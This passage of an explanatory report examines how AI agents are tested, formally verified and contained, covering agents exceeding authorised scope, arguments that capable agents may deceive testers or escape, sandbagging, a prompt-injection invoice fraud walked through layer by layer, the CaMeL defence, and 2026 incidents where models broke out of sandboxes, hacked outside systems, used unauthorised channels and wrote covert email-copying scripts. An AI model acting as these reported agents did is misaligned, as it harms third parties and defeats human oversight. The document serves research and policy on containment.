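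OpenAI, by contrast, found that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks from OpenAI staff's use of its coding agent, Astra also received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Both AISI's and OpenAI's findings could be right, because AISI looked for one kind of breach under pressure and OpenAI covered a broad range of work. A breach rate applies only to the set of inputs tested. AISI's design is more informative about rare, severe breaches, since a broad sample may contain few situations likely to lead to one.

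*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) reports that, like Astra, most of the models AISI tested took some unsanctioned actions in similar simulations, Anthropic's Mythos 5 most often. AISI began that work after its agents acted against real people and organisations during a test in July 2026. Some models that held back said an attack would be harmful or out of scope, while others cited practical obstacles. A simple count treats both as clean runs, but a model that stopped only because of an obstacle may go further once it becomes more capable.

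Tests like these can lead a developer to cancel a release. In September 2026, Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* said that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* links the decision to the behaviour that AISI had found in GPT-6 Astra.

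### Testing an agent that plans far ahead

*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, *Science*, 2024) argues that testing fails altogether for some long-term planning agents, which choose actions according to how well they serve a goal over a long period. An agent that learns to maximise rewards has an incentive to secure them permanently. People might switch it off or change its goal, so it has reason to deceive them and escape their control if it gets the opportunity.

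Testers can find out whether an agent would do this by giving it a real opportunity to take control, but if the agent takes it, the test causes the disaster it was meant to detect. If testers use a simulation instead, a sufficiently capable agent may recognise it and behave well until a real opportunity comes. In the formula above, the share of recognised tests then approaches 100%, and clean runs no longer count as evidence of safety. Cohen and colleagues conclude that the law should prohibit developers from building sufficiently capable agents of this kind and should strictly control the resources needed to build them. CHAI's *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), a summary from Cohen's research centre at Berkeley, describes a general need to plan for AI systems "that cannot be safely tested".

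The argument depends heavily on the words "sufficiently capable". Current models do not reliably recognise simulations, and AISI's tests of Astra were safe and revealed a good deal. Testers also do not have to rely on an agent's good behaviour if they can show that it is too weak to take control. METR takes roughly this position on current models, and considers their limited capability a more important check on catastrophic risk than their good intentions. But a capability test works only if the model tries, and that assumption is weaker now that OpenAI has failed to detect underperformance in models told to underperform.

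Another reply is that a test can use a small opportunity. A company could let its agent believe it can divert €50, watch what it does, and lose little if it takes the money. This would catch an agent that steals whenever it can. But an agent that plans far ahead would have reason to pass up a small opportunity and wait for a larger one, so the test is least useful for the systems that Cohen and colleagues have in mind.

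Clean test results could become hard to interpret. METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's open cheating partly reassuring, since it suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour. If later models misbehaved much less, METR would worry that they had learned to avoid detection. To tell whether a model is behaving well or hiding its misbehaviour, METR wants deep access to a company's internal systems, which testers do not usually get before a release.

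Other proposals would limit how independently agents can act instead of banning the most capable ones. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) combines mandatory testing with ceilings on agency, some specific to a field of use. *Position* (2025) argues for regulating agents by the sequences of actions they carry out autonomously. Software can count the steps an agent takes between human approvals, and the count does not depend on whether the agent knows it is being tested.

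## What mathematical proof can show about a limit

A test covers only the runs that someone tries, while a formal proof can cover every run. For example, suppose a short program divides the smaller of two numbers by the larger. Two tests, one with 4 and 2 and one with 8 and 16, run every line without a crash. But the program crashes on −1 and 0, because the larger number is zero. Anyone trying to prove that the program never crashes would have to show that the larger number is never zero, and would discover that it can be.

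In formal verification, engineers describe the program and the desired property in mathematical language, and a computer checks each step of the proof. The proof shows that if certain assumptions hold, the program has the property on every run. The proposed rule requires a claim of this kind, and a proof can support it if the assumptions are true.

### A kernel with a proof

An operating system's kernel controls which programs can use the computer's memory, processor and devices. seL4 is a small kernel with 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2010, *seL4*). Its developers, researchers in Australia, wrote an exact specification of what the kernel should do and proved that the C code meets it. In the first version of the proof, described by Klein (2009), they assumed that the compiler, the assembly code, the boot code, the hardware and the management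 of its caches (small, fast memory stores) were correct.

The seL4 project later proved that the binary code the processor runs also matches the specification, so nobody has to trust the compiler. It also proved that the specification guarantees some security properties, such as that no program can write to memory without authority.

seL4's developers put the total effort at about 25 person-years, including new research and tools, and think they could repeat it in under 10, according to Trustworthy Systems, their research group. One of them wrote in *verified software can and will be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016), on the microkerneldude blog, that seL4 cost less than $400 per line, not counting the tools. A comparable kernel without a proof cost a third to half as much. These are the developers' own figures, but they suggest that proof is affordable for small, critical programs. At $400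 per line, however, the Linux kernel's roughly 40 million lines would cost $16 billion, and Ammann notes in *Safeguarded AI* that the effort has historically scaled poorly with program size.

Verified components, including seL4, also withstood sustained attacks by professional testers on real systems, including a helicopter, in a programme run by DARPA, the American military research agency. The proof's assumptions have proved less reliable. In January 2018, researchers published Spectre and Meltdown, two attacks on processors that predict which instructions will come next and run them early. The processor discards the results of wrong predictions, but traces remain in its caches, and a program can use them to recover secrets by timing memory accesses.

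seL4's proof that secrets do not leak leaves out such timing channels. It assumes that the mathematical model of the hardware includes every route by which information can travel, and seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* admits, "We know this not to be the case." Sison (2026) cites tests in which ordinary x86 and Arm processors had no instruction for clearing much of their internal state, so software could not close some of the channels at all. Researchers are now trying to prove that seL4 blocks timing leaks on hardware that allows it.

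Another attack, Rowhammer, reads the same rows of memory so often that bits flip in neighbouring rows. It can change data the attacker has no permission to write, even if the kernel's code has no faults. A regulator who accepted a proof would have to keep checking its assumptions, just as a reactor operator has to re-examine the safety analysis when the core's reactivity differs from the prediction.

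### A world model, a specification and a verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving AI systems similar guarantees. The approach needs a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect its surroundings, called a world model, and one of which effects are acceptable, called a safety specification. A verifier then produces evidence that the system meets the specification in the world model. This evidence can be a proof that the system never breaches the specification or an upper limit on the probability that it does.

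One scale ranks verifiers from Level 0 to Level 10. Ordinary testing is near the bottom because it gives no measure of what the testers missed. A strong guarantee needs at least Level 8, at which the verifier can calculate how much of the system's possible behaviour it has not yet covered. At Level 9, the verifier produces a reliable upper limit, possibly zero, on the probability of failure. At Level 10, the proof is also short enough for people to read.

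Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, so most people would not need to be able to read it. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) cites a 300-line program that can check any proof written in a standard system of mathematics. A developer could therefore use an untrusted AI to search for the proof, and a regulator could run the checker. People would still have to read the specification and the world model, because the checker cannot detect that either one describes the wrong thing.

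### Proofs for the invoice agent

The furniture manufacturer's daily cap of €100,000 is easy to prove. The world model needs only one changing quantity, s, the total that the agent has drafted today. When the agent requests a draft of a euros, the company's software calculates a new total s′:

s′ = s + a, if 0 < a ≤ 10,000 and s + a ≤ 100,000

s′ = s, otherwise (the software refuses the draft)

The specification is that s never exceeds 100,000. The day starts with s = 0. If s is within the cap before a request, it is within the cap afterwards, because the software either leaves s unchanged or updates it only after checking that the new total is within the cap. The cap therefore holds after any number of requests. Like the cap on single drafts, it holds whichever model the company uses.

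The proof can still mislead the company if the world model is wrong. For example, the proof assumes that the software handles one request at a time. Suppose s is €95,000 and two copies of the agent each request €4,000 at the same moment. If the software checks both against the old total, it will approve both, and the real total will be €103,000.

A mistake in the specification can do the same. Without the condition 0 < a, the agent could enter a credit of −€10,000 and then draft another €10,000 payment. The value of s would still never exceed 100,000, but the company could pay out more than that in a day.

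The company could reuse existing proofs for file access. If the agent ran on the seL4 kernel, the kernel's proof would show that the agent cannot write to memory without permission, assuming someone had set the permissions correctly. The company would also have to verify the file system, which runs on top of the kernel. The proof would not cover the accounting server, which is a separate machine.

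The company may not need to formalise a skill to prove a limit on what the system does. It can prove that no draft names a bank account that is not on file, even though nobody can write a formula for reading a blurred scan correctly. Dalrymple and colleagues make the same point about automated cars, where engineers can define a collision even if they cannot define what it means to recognise a pedestrian.

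Now suppose the company lets the agent answer suppliers' emails and declares that it will never deceive them. A rule against false statements would be too weak. If the agent tells a supplier "our clerks are reviewing your invoice" when the company has already decided not to pay, the statement may be true, but the supplier will probably expect the money. A formal definition of deception would have to cover what the supplier comes to believe and what the agent "believes" itself, and nobody can reliably extract beliefs from a language model. People would also disagree about whether some borderline messages were deceptive.

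The company could use a proxy instead, such as a rule that every date and amount in an email must match the accounts. Software can check that, and the company could prove that no email goes out without the check. But a proxy that works in normal use may fail once a system tries to satisfy it, as Dalrymple and colleagues warn. An agent under pressure to keep suppliers patient could mislead them without mentioning a date or an amount.

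### How accurate a world model has to be

Tegmark and Omohundro, a physicist and a computer scientist, want to extend proof to every machine that a dangerous AI might use. In their proposal, software carries a proof that it meets its specification, and hardware runs only software that has one. A DNA synthesiser would make only sequences that come with a proof of safety, and AI chips would run only certified programs. The hardware would need proofs too, including proofs that it detects tampering, because attackers have broken into formally verified systems through the physical properties of their chips.

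"Provably Safe Systems: The Only Path to Controllable AGI" (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) argues that mathematical proof of safety is the only way to control AI that matches or exceeds people at most tasks. The argument starts from Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement that is true in all models of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. The paper concludes that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a sufficiently capable AI may find it.

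This argument shows less than claimed. A true statement about a finite machine always has a proof, even if that proof is just a list of every case, but the list may be too long to write out. Failing to find a proof therefore does not mean that a violation exists. The theorem also applies only to the mathematical description of the machine, and a physical chip can depart from that description, as happens with Rowhammer.

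Critics doubt that the description can ever be good enough. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who is "quite unconvinced" that provably safe AI of this kind is feasible. He suspects it would work only for an imaginary design that needs impossible amounts of computing power, and says a proof based on today's physics could become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories. Another researcher quoted there considers hard guarantees impossible for adaptive systems in unpredictable environments.

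Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If it is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system that provably meets its specification in the model will meet it in reality over n steps with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

For the invoice agent, an ε of one in a million per invoice and 17,500 invoices a year give about a 98.3% chance of a year without a mismatch between the model and reality. But someone has to justify that ε. If the evidence comes from comparing the model with reality on sample invoices, the 3/n rule applies again, and the company needs three million comparisons without a mismatch.

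They also argue that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated plans, the world must be predictable enough to model. This seems the weakest of their replies, because a proof has to cover every plan, while an attacker needs only one that works and can adjust it along the way. Their third reply, which is stronger, is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and building a world model at least requires people to write those assumptions down.

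People are the hardest part of the world to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing everything a person might do and requiring the proof to hold for all of it. What can be proved then depends heavily on the list. If the manufacturer's clerks can only release or reject the agent's drafts, the manufacturer cannot lose more than €100,000 a day from those drafts, however badly the clerks choose. But the clerks also have the login for the bank's website, and a persuasive note from the agent might lead them to pay any account. If the list includes such payments, the only provable limit is whatever the bank lets the clerks send. The manufacturer could get a better guarantee by restricting the clerks' login than by studying the agent.

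### Proofs about neural networks

The proofs for seL4 and the spending cap concern ordinary software. It is possible to prove things about a trained network directly, but the results are much narrower. A tiny example shows why the calculation is hard. Let x and y be inputs between 0 and 1, and let the network's output be

z = max(0, x − y) + max(0, x + y − 1)

Each of the two terms is a neuron that is either off (zero) or on. A quick method bounds each neuron separately. Neither can exceed 1, so z cannot exceed 2. That is true but too loose to prove a declared limit of 1.5. Checking the four combinations of on and off gives a better answer:

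| First neuron | Second neuron | Output z | Highest possible value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | 0 | 0 |
| On | Off | x − y | 1 |
| Off | On | x + y − 1 | 1 |
| On | On | 2x − 1 | 1 |

The output never exceeds 1, so the limit of 1.5 holds. But the number of combinations doubles with each neuron, so 300 neurons have about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Verification tools use quick bounds and split into cases only where those bounds are too loose.

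In 2017, researchers at Stanford verified properties of networks of 300 neurons designed to help drones avoid collisions. One was that a network would not report "clear of conflict" when another aircraft was straight ahead and approaching. Later tools handle far larger networks if the property is simple. The 2022 round of an annual verification competition included an image classifier with about 138 million parameters. Contestants had to prove that small changes to a particular image's pixels could not change its label, and the best tools did so in some cases.

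GPT-3 already had 175 billion parameters in 2020, more than a thousand times as many. But size is probably a smaller obstacle than the kind of property to be proved. A claim that a language model will never help someone make a weapon is unlike the drone's property, which involves a few measured quantities, or the image property, which covers only images close to one picture.

Tegmark and Omohundro say the inner workings of language models are "far too messy" to verify easily. They propose using neural networks to discover methods, then having AI tools turn those methods into ordinary code that people can verify. They argue that networks are valuable because they learn well, and that conventional code could run the learned method just as efficiently. They concede that a system may need roughly human-level intelligence before it can convert its own knowledge into code, which might be too late.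 A second AI could instead extract the methods by examining the network from outside, but no one has done this for a whole language model.

### Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest public test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It began in 2024 under David Dalrymple, the lead author of the paper on guaranteed safe AI. The original plan was to show that advanced AI could do useful work, with mathematical guarantees, in areas such as energy grids and clinical trials. A "gatekeeper" would check the AI's outputs against a world model and a specification. ARIA hoped this demonstration would build consensus for deploying powerful AI only behind such gatekeepers.

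In November 2025 ARIA dropped a plan to spend £18 million on specialised machine learning for the gatekeeper and put the money into tools for writing and checking proofs instead. Commercial models were improving so fast that Dalrymple expected them to gain the necessary skills anyway, as he explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025).

ARIA then cancelled the second phase of the work on physical systems such as energy grids. That phase was meant to demonstrate a safer alternative to selling open access to general-purpose chatbots. By then, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that companies might keep high-risk AI from the public. Dalrymple became an adviser, and Nora Ammann took over as director. Her May 2026 plan describes timely international agreement on gatekeepers as less likely and concentrates on cybersecurity.

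The results so far are mostly groundwork. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists more than a dozen theory teams that have worked on a common mathematical language for world models, specifications and proofs, and some of their projects have finished. Another team interviewed over 80 people who work in drug supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes they described. ARIA now wants teams to use AI to write security-critical software with machine-checked proofs, and a separate team will attack the software. Dalrymple's preferred demonstration in 2025 was a verified firewall for connections between power stations, water systems and similar infrastructure.

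The change of aim matters for a ban on unbounded AI because the gatekeeper would have provided evidence about an AI's effects in a risky domain, which is close to what such a ban requires. A verified firewall protects other people's systems from attack, but its proof would provide little evidence about the AI that helped write it.

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Some researchers argue that a theorem makes provably safe AI impossible, regardless of funding. In *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, Haider draws on a 2021 paper in which Alfonseca and colleagues apply the halting problem to superintelligence.

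The halting problem is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can do this correctly in every case. Suppose a program H could. Someone could then write a program D that takes any program p, uses H to find out whether p stops when it receives its own code as input, and does the opposite. If H predicts that p stops, D runs forever, and otherwise D stops. When D receives its own code, H's prediction about it must be wrong.

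Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, generalises this result. If a property concerns what programs compute rather than how their code is written, and some programs have it while others lack it, then no program can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property. "Never causes harm" seems to be such a property if harm depends only on the program's outputs.

The argument of Alfonseca and colleagues uses the same idea. Given any program p and input x, build a new program q that runs p on x and then does something harmful. The harmful step happens only if p stops, so

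q causes harm exactly when p stops on x

No program can perfectly detect harmful programs, because it would then solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Haider concludes that complete containment of a superintelligent AI is impossible and that researchers should work on reducing risk instead.

The theorem concerns one checker that must give the right answer for all programs. It does not imply that any particular program lacks a proof. A program that only prints "hello" provably never sends an email, and the rule for the €100,000 cap has a proof that fits in a paragraph. A checker can also avoid the theorem by approving only programs that come with a valid proof and rejecting all others, including some that are safe. A regulator who puts the burden of proof on developers does the same.

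Engineers can then design systems that pass. seL4's developers did so, and Klein, Andronick and colleagues describe the design choices that made the proof manageable in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*. Resource limits also help, because Turing's argument depends on programs that might run forever, and the invoice agent must stop after five minutes. In principle, someone could check every possible run of a system with fixed limits on time and memory, although the number of runs would be astronomical for a language model.

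Haider also cites Löb's theorem, which implies that a consistent formal system cannot, in general, prove its own soundness. This is a serious problem for an AI that must certify its own successors, because it would need to trust a system that reasons at least as powerfully as it does. A small outside checker need not certify itself, since people can read its code and decide whether to accept its axioms.

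The impossibility results matter most for an agent that can write and run any program. If the furniture manufacturer gave its agent a command line, nobody could build a checker that correctly predicted the effects of every program the agent might write. The company could still prove a limit on which files, servers and accounts those programs can reach.

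## Enforcing limits from outside the model

A limit on a model's access to files, servers or accounts will hold regardless of what the model does only if software, hardware or people outside the model enforce it. Companies usually combine several layers of enforcement so that a harmful action has to get past all of them. The X-62A needed little more than its safety trips and a human pilot, but an office agent needs more layers because its actions are more varied and many of them are messages.

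### One payment request, layer by layer

Suppose a fraudster breaks into the mailbox of one of the furniture manufacturer's timber suppliers and sends an invoice that matches a genuine order for €8,400 of oak but says the supplier has changed banks. The model behind the invoice agent treats the change as real and requests a draft payment to the new account.

The agent's software runs in a sandbox, here a virtual machine (a simulated computer inside a real one) that holds only the files the agent needs. The sandbox blocks attempts to open other files or start other programs. The payment request does neither, so the sandbox allows it. Sandboxes are weakest where they share resources with other machines, such as hardware, storage and software updates.

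A network filter compares the destination of every connection with the list of three permitted servers. The accounting server is on the list, so the request passes again. The filter does not check what action the request would trigger on that server, and it does not control where the server connects next, so the agent's real reach depends on every machine those three servers can connect to.

Counters check the agent's quotas. This is its sixth tool call out of 30, and €8,400 is below the cap for one draft. But a counter measures only how much the agent uses, and an attacker can exploit the quota itself. If the fraudster sent junk invoices until the day's €50 budget for model fees ran out, honest suppliers would have to wait even though the agent had broken no limit. *Bounded Autonomy* proposes a defence against attacks like this, which exhaust an agent's resources.

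The time limit also allows the request, which comes 40 seconds into the permitted five minutes. Stopping the agent when time runs out does not undo the drafts it has already written.

The request finally fails at the tool permissions. The software compares the account number with the one on file for the supplier, finds a mismatch and blocks the draft. This check relies on the file being correct, so if the fraudster had already persuaded a clerk by phone to update the supplier's record, the draft would have gone through.

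The agent then refers the invoice to the clerks with the code for "bank details differ" and a note saying the supplier has confirmed the new account. Every layer lets this message through, because referring invoices is part of the agent's job. The clerks can see the invoice and the note but cannot tell who wrote the email. A call to the supplier's phone number on file would show whether the supplier changed its account, because neither the agent nor the fraudster controls that number.

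Clerks who approve an AI agent's actions may not use their own judgment. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a study for Britain's nuclear regulator, warns that people who have seen an AI handle simple cases well may trust it on harder ones, and that people may start ignoring a system that raises too many false alarms. A company that relies on human approval therefore has to give its clerks enough time and information to disagree with the agent.

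### When outside limits are enough

According to Adelard, a nuclear operator could tolerate every possible failure of an AI component only after determining the complete range of possible outputs and showing that the plant stays safe for all of them. The limit could come from ordinary software that caps a value, or from a valve that physically cannot open past a certain point. The €10,000 cap on drafts works the same way.

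Adelard expects outside enforcement to work only when the outputs are simple or physical barriers confine the system, as with a robot in an enclosed space. For an agent that plans long sequences of actions, probably nobody could list every sequence and decide which are safe, so a monitor could react only after the system had reached an unsafe state. Adelard is also wary of monitors that rely on the AI's own confidence scores, because these are not reliable probabilities.

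Even where the limits work, they do not show that the AI is useful. Adelard points out that a random number generator behind the same limits would be just as safe. Tighter limits are easier to monitor but leave less reason to use AI.

### CaMeL: keeping untrusted text out of the plan

In the payment example, the fraudulent sentence reached the model that chooses the agent's next step. CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), a design Google DeepMind published in 2025, prevents this by dividing the work between two language models.

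*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a planning model receives only the user's request and writes a short program that sets out which tools to use and in what order. A reading model, which has no tools, extracts facts from untrusted text. An ordinary program called the interpreter then runs the plan. It labels each value with its source and who may read it, and checks each tool call against the company's rules before making it.

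The invoice agent's plan would be to read the eight fields, look up the order and the supplier, draft a payment if everything matches, and otherwise refer the invoice. A hidden instruction in the PDF could make the reading model report a false amount, but it could not add a step to the plan, because the planning model wrote the program without seeing the PDF.

Rules about data have to guard against a false amount on an invoice. One sample rule in *CaMeLoT* forbids sending money if the recipient or the amount came from untrusted text. The furniture manufacturer could easily meet the condition on recipients, since it takes account numbers from its own records. But its amounts come from invoices, so the rule would block every payment unless the company added an exception for amounts that match an order.

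CaMeL's rules apply to one tool call at a time, so they cannot easily express a requirement that every invoice must end in a draft or a referral. *CaMeLoT* adds a check before the plan runs. It turns the plan into a map of possible steps, and a program called a model checker searches every path for a violation. If it finds one, the planning model receives that path and tries to repair the plan. The map simplifies loops, so the check may reject some safe plans.

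### What CaMeL costs

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL in groups of agents where a coordinator delegates work to specialists. When each agent ran CaMeL separately, the coordinator could include text from an untrusted document in its message to a specialist, and the specialist treated the whole message as trusted. The paper's extended version of CaMeL sends instructions and data through separate channels. Ilia Shumailov co-wrote both this paper and the original CaMeL paper.

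The security tests used simulated office, banking, messaging and travel tasks, with 949 attack attempts for each model in each setup. The usefulness tests used 112 separate tasks in managing industrial equipment. The table shows the results for five models, from Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite to the much stronger GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.

| Measure | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Extended version |
|---|---|---|---|
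| Successful attacks, average of five models | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Successful attacks, GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Successful attacks, GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Fall in task completion, average of five models | – | 21.6 points | about 25 points |
| Fall in task completion, two strongest models | – | 13.4 points | about 14 points |

CaMeL made the most difference for older models, which fell for many of the attacks. GPT-5.5 resisted all of them without CaMeL, so these results alone may not justify losing about 14 points of task completion to use it. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that the attacks in their benchmark may have been too weak, since a large study with adaptive attackers found some that worked against every leading model it tested. CaMeL's design protects the plan regardless of which attacks anyone has tried.

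Most of the lost tasks failed because the planning model had to commit to a plan before seeing any data. If a document shows that the task needs an extra step, an ordinary agent can add it, but a CaMeL agent can follow only the paths already in its program. In other cases, a specialist could not find the requested data and instead returned data for a nearby date or a similar machine, and the coordinator's plan continued unchanged.

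The drop in task completion looks more reasonable next to the drop caused by a filter that screens incoming text. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested one such filter, PIGuard, with DeepSeek-v4-Pro. Task completion fell from 89.5% to 54.4%, and attacks generated to get past the defence still succeeded 8.2% of the time. The two studies used different tasks and models, so this comparison is rough.

The guarantee also has gaps. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL with all data rules switched off, so their figures measure only how well it protects the plan. Untrusted text can still influence which of the planned branches the agent takes. Other researchers found that CaMeL's interpreter sometimes fails to detect that a value depends indirectly on untrusted text. Programmers could fix this software flaw, but an inspector would have to check for it.

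The invoice agent would probably lose little, because its steps are the same for every invoice. The company's engineers could write the plan once and use a model only to read the invoices. A general assistant would lose more, because its next step often depends on what it has just read.

### Apollo's case for regulating an AI's surroundings

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research argue that policymakers worried about losing control of AI should focus on what surrounds a system. Existing rules mostly concern a system's capabilities and propensities (what it tends to do in practice). Stix and colleagues agree that these would be the ideal basis for rules, but think researchers understand them too poorly for regulators to act on them now.

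Researchers have no agreed list of the abilities that would let an AI escape human control, and they disagree about what each ability consists of. For example, they dispute whether an AI must be able to copy itself to pose this kind of risk. Nobody knows at what level an ability becomes dangerous, or how to account for abilities that are dangerous only in combination. Companies' thresholds also measure different things. One of Anthropic's was whether a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, and one of Google DeepMind's was whether a model had substantially accelerated AI development.

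Stix and colleagues therefore propose acting on three things that people can already control:

- **Deployment context** is a system's intended use and the setting in which it operates. A military AI that transcribes old archives carries much less risk than one that helps select targets. Policymakers should identify high-stakes settings, including critical infrastructure and AI research, and work out how a failure could spread to connected systems.
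- **Affordances** are the resources and opportunities that let a system affect the world, such as an internet connection. Developers should remove any that the task does not need, and consider every action that the remaining ones make possible.
- **Permissions** are what the system may do with its affordances. An AI might be able to open a social media site but have no permission to post there. Developers should grant only the minimum that the task requires.

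They add that future systems might manipulate people into granting more affordances or permissions. They would reject some uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits or safeguards.

An inspector could check much of this today, without waiting for agreement about capabilities. But the proposal still depends on judging capability, because nobody can list every action that a command line makes possible without some idea of how good the system is at programming. As with the airline's chatbot, a set of permissions that safely contains one model may not contain its successor.

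Stix and colleagues call their approach complementary to work on capabilities and expect it to become less effective. Restrictions make a system less useful, so companies and governments will be under pressure to relax them. More advanced systems may also find ways around them. Apollo Research's summary of the work, *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), warns that these dynamics may erode the controls over time. Within eight months of that warning, AI agents had got around limits a leading company had placed on them.

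### Limits that failed in 2026

The table divides the main containment failures of 2026 into those where nobody had set up the limit properly and those where the system defeated it.

| Incident | Declared limit | What failed | Type of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's tests and Hugging Face, July | No access to the internet | Isolation controls and shared infrastructure | Defeated |
| Anthropic's tests, disclosed in July | A simulation with no internet access | The test environment had a live connection | Badly set up |
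| OpenAI's training run, 20 September | Restricted internet access | Network filter | Defeated |

The July incident happened while OpenAI was testing several models' hacking abilities with some of their safeguards reduced. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models exploited weaknesses in infrastructure that the tests shared with other work, reached the internet and broke into outside systems. They also communicated with one another through unauthorised channels.

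Monitoring also failed. The Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* dates the intrusion at Hugging Face to between 11 and 13 July, but OpenAI did not detect suspicious activity on its own systems until 19 July. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the behaviour behind the attack had emerged in OpenAI's research environment in May. OpenAI conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Its planned fixes include stronger network protections, tighter confinement of running programs, regular automated security tests and better alerts.

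During tests, Anthropic's models broke into the real systems of three organisations without having to defeat any isolation. *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the company had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access. But a misunderstanding with Irregular, the firm that helped run the tests, had left the environment online, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

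Anthropic found these incidents in six of the 141,006 test runs it reviewed. It began the review after OpenAI disclosed its own incident, so no one discovered the open connection until another company had an accident.

The Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) that an agent got past a network filter during training in September and contacted an outside chatbot, and that OpenAI stopped the run.

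OpenAI disclosed another case on 18 November, in which no outside limit is known to have failed. The Hindustan Times reports that an agent wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them. OpenAI suspects, but is not sure, that training the model to resist prompt injection caused the behaviour. If so, safety training had an unexpected side effect, which is a reason not to rely on training alone.

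The two types of failure need different inspections. An inspector can try to reach the internet from inside the sandbox to find a connection that should not exist. The test takes little effort, and the developer could repeat it after every change, as reactor operators do with their safety equipment. This would probably have caught Anthropic's problem.

A check of the settings might have found nothing wrong with OpenAI's isolation, because the weakness was in the software that enforced it. Finding such weaknesses takes skilled attackers, possibly including AI models at least as capable as the one being contained. The results of such an attack test also go out of date when a stronger model arrives, as AISI found with its Zero Energy network.

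### Can outside limits satisfy the law?

A law could require a developer to show that a system cannot exceed its declared bounds. Limits enforced from outside the model could meet that requirement if they covered every channel through which the system can affect the world, and if someone other than the developer checked them.

Covering every channel is harder than listing the tools. The invoice agent's channels include its three servers, its files, the clerks' queue, anything its sandbox shares with other machines, and the company that supplies the model. The supplier receives the text of every invoice and runs the model on its own computers, outside the manufacturer's sandbox. The manufacturer would need evidence from the supplier that nothing leaves by that route.

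The checker also needs to be free to choose what to examine. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to analyse the July incident, and they published a 91-page report. But OpenAI asked them to cover only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period excludes the behaviour that emerged in May and the days before OpenAI noticed the problem. A regulator judging whether a limit holds would want to set the dates itself.

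The law would also have to cover systems that developers run internally. Every incident in the table happened during testing or training, before any customer was involved, so a rule that applied only to products on sale would not have covered any of them.

### Why the same evidence fails for a model

Limits enforced from outside a model could not satisfy a rule that requires the model itself to be bounded. Anyone with access to the model's weights can copy them and run the model on another computer with different tools and no network filter, where none of the original limits will apply.

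Keeping a model's weights in a secure data centre is a good reason to trust the systems there, but it doesn't make the model less capable. That reason no longer applies if someone steals the weights, and it never applies if the developer publishes them. A developer that rents out its model can still block some requests on its own servers, though its customers choose most of the surrounding software.

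### People as a channel

A system can have effects beyond any technical limit when people act on its output. Adelard gives the example of an AI that analyses a plant's records and has no connection to the safety equipment, but can still affect safety because an operator may act on its diagnosis. Adelard considers advice harder to handle than information. An operator can usually check a fact elsewhere, but it is much harder to work out what advice an AI might give and why.

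The furniture manufacturer can narrow this channel by limiting what its clerks can do with the bank login. A company that offers a chatbot to the public has no such control over its users. The chatbot might have no tools, files or internet access and still tell someone how to make a poison. Its developer could prove limits on everything else, but not on what that person does with the instructions.

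A legislator could limit the rule to effects that the system causes directly. Most outside limits could then qualify, but the rule would no longer cover help with weapons, one of the main dangers that worry supporters of a ban. If the rule also covers what people do with the system's output, the developer needs evidence about the model's knowledge or the filters on its answers.

### ControlAI's clause on breakout

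ControlAI's international brief includes a separate prohibition on breakout, under which AI systems must not be able to escape their designated environments. They must also not be able to connect to outside computers, "even with authorisation", if the regulator judges such extensive access inherently unsafe.

The breakout clause is stricter than the brief's clause on unbounded AI, which calls for an argument that a system won't use dangerous capabilities. The breakout clause covers whether a system can get out, even if it never tries. An accidentally open connection like the one in Anthropic's tests could violate the clause before any model used it.

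The words "even with authorisation" mean that there are some permissions an owner cannot grant. Apollo's warning about manipulation gives one reason, since a system might persuade its owner to grant access. A system can also misjudge whether it has permission, as GPT-6 Astra did when it treated an automated reply as approval. An owner who benefits from giving an agent wide access may not suffer the harm if it attacks someone else.

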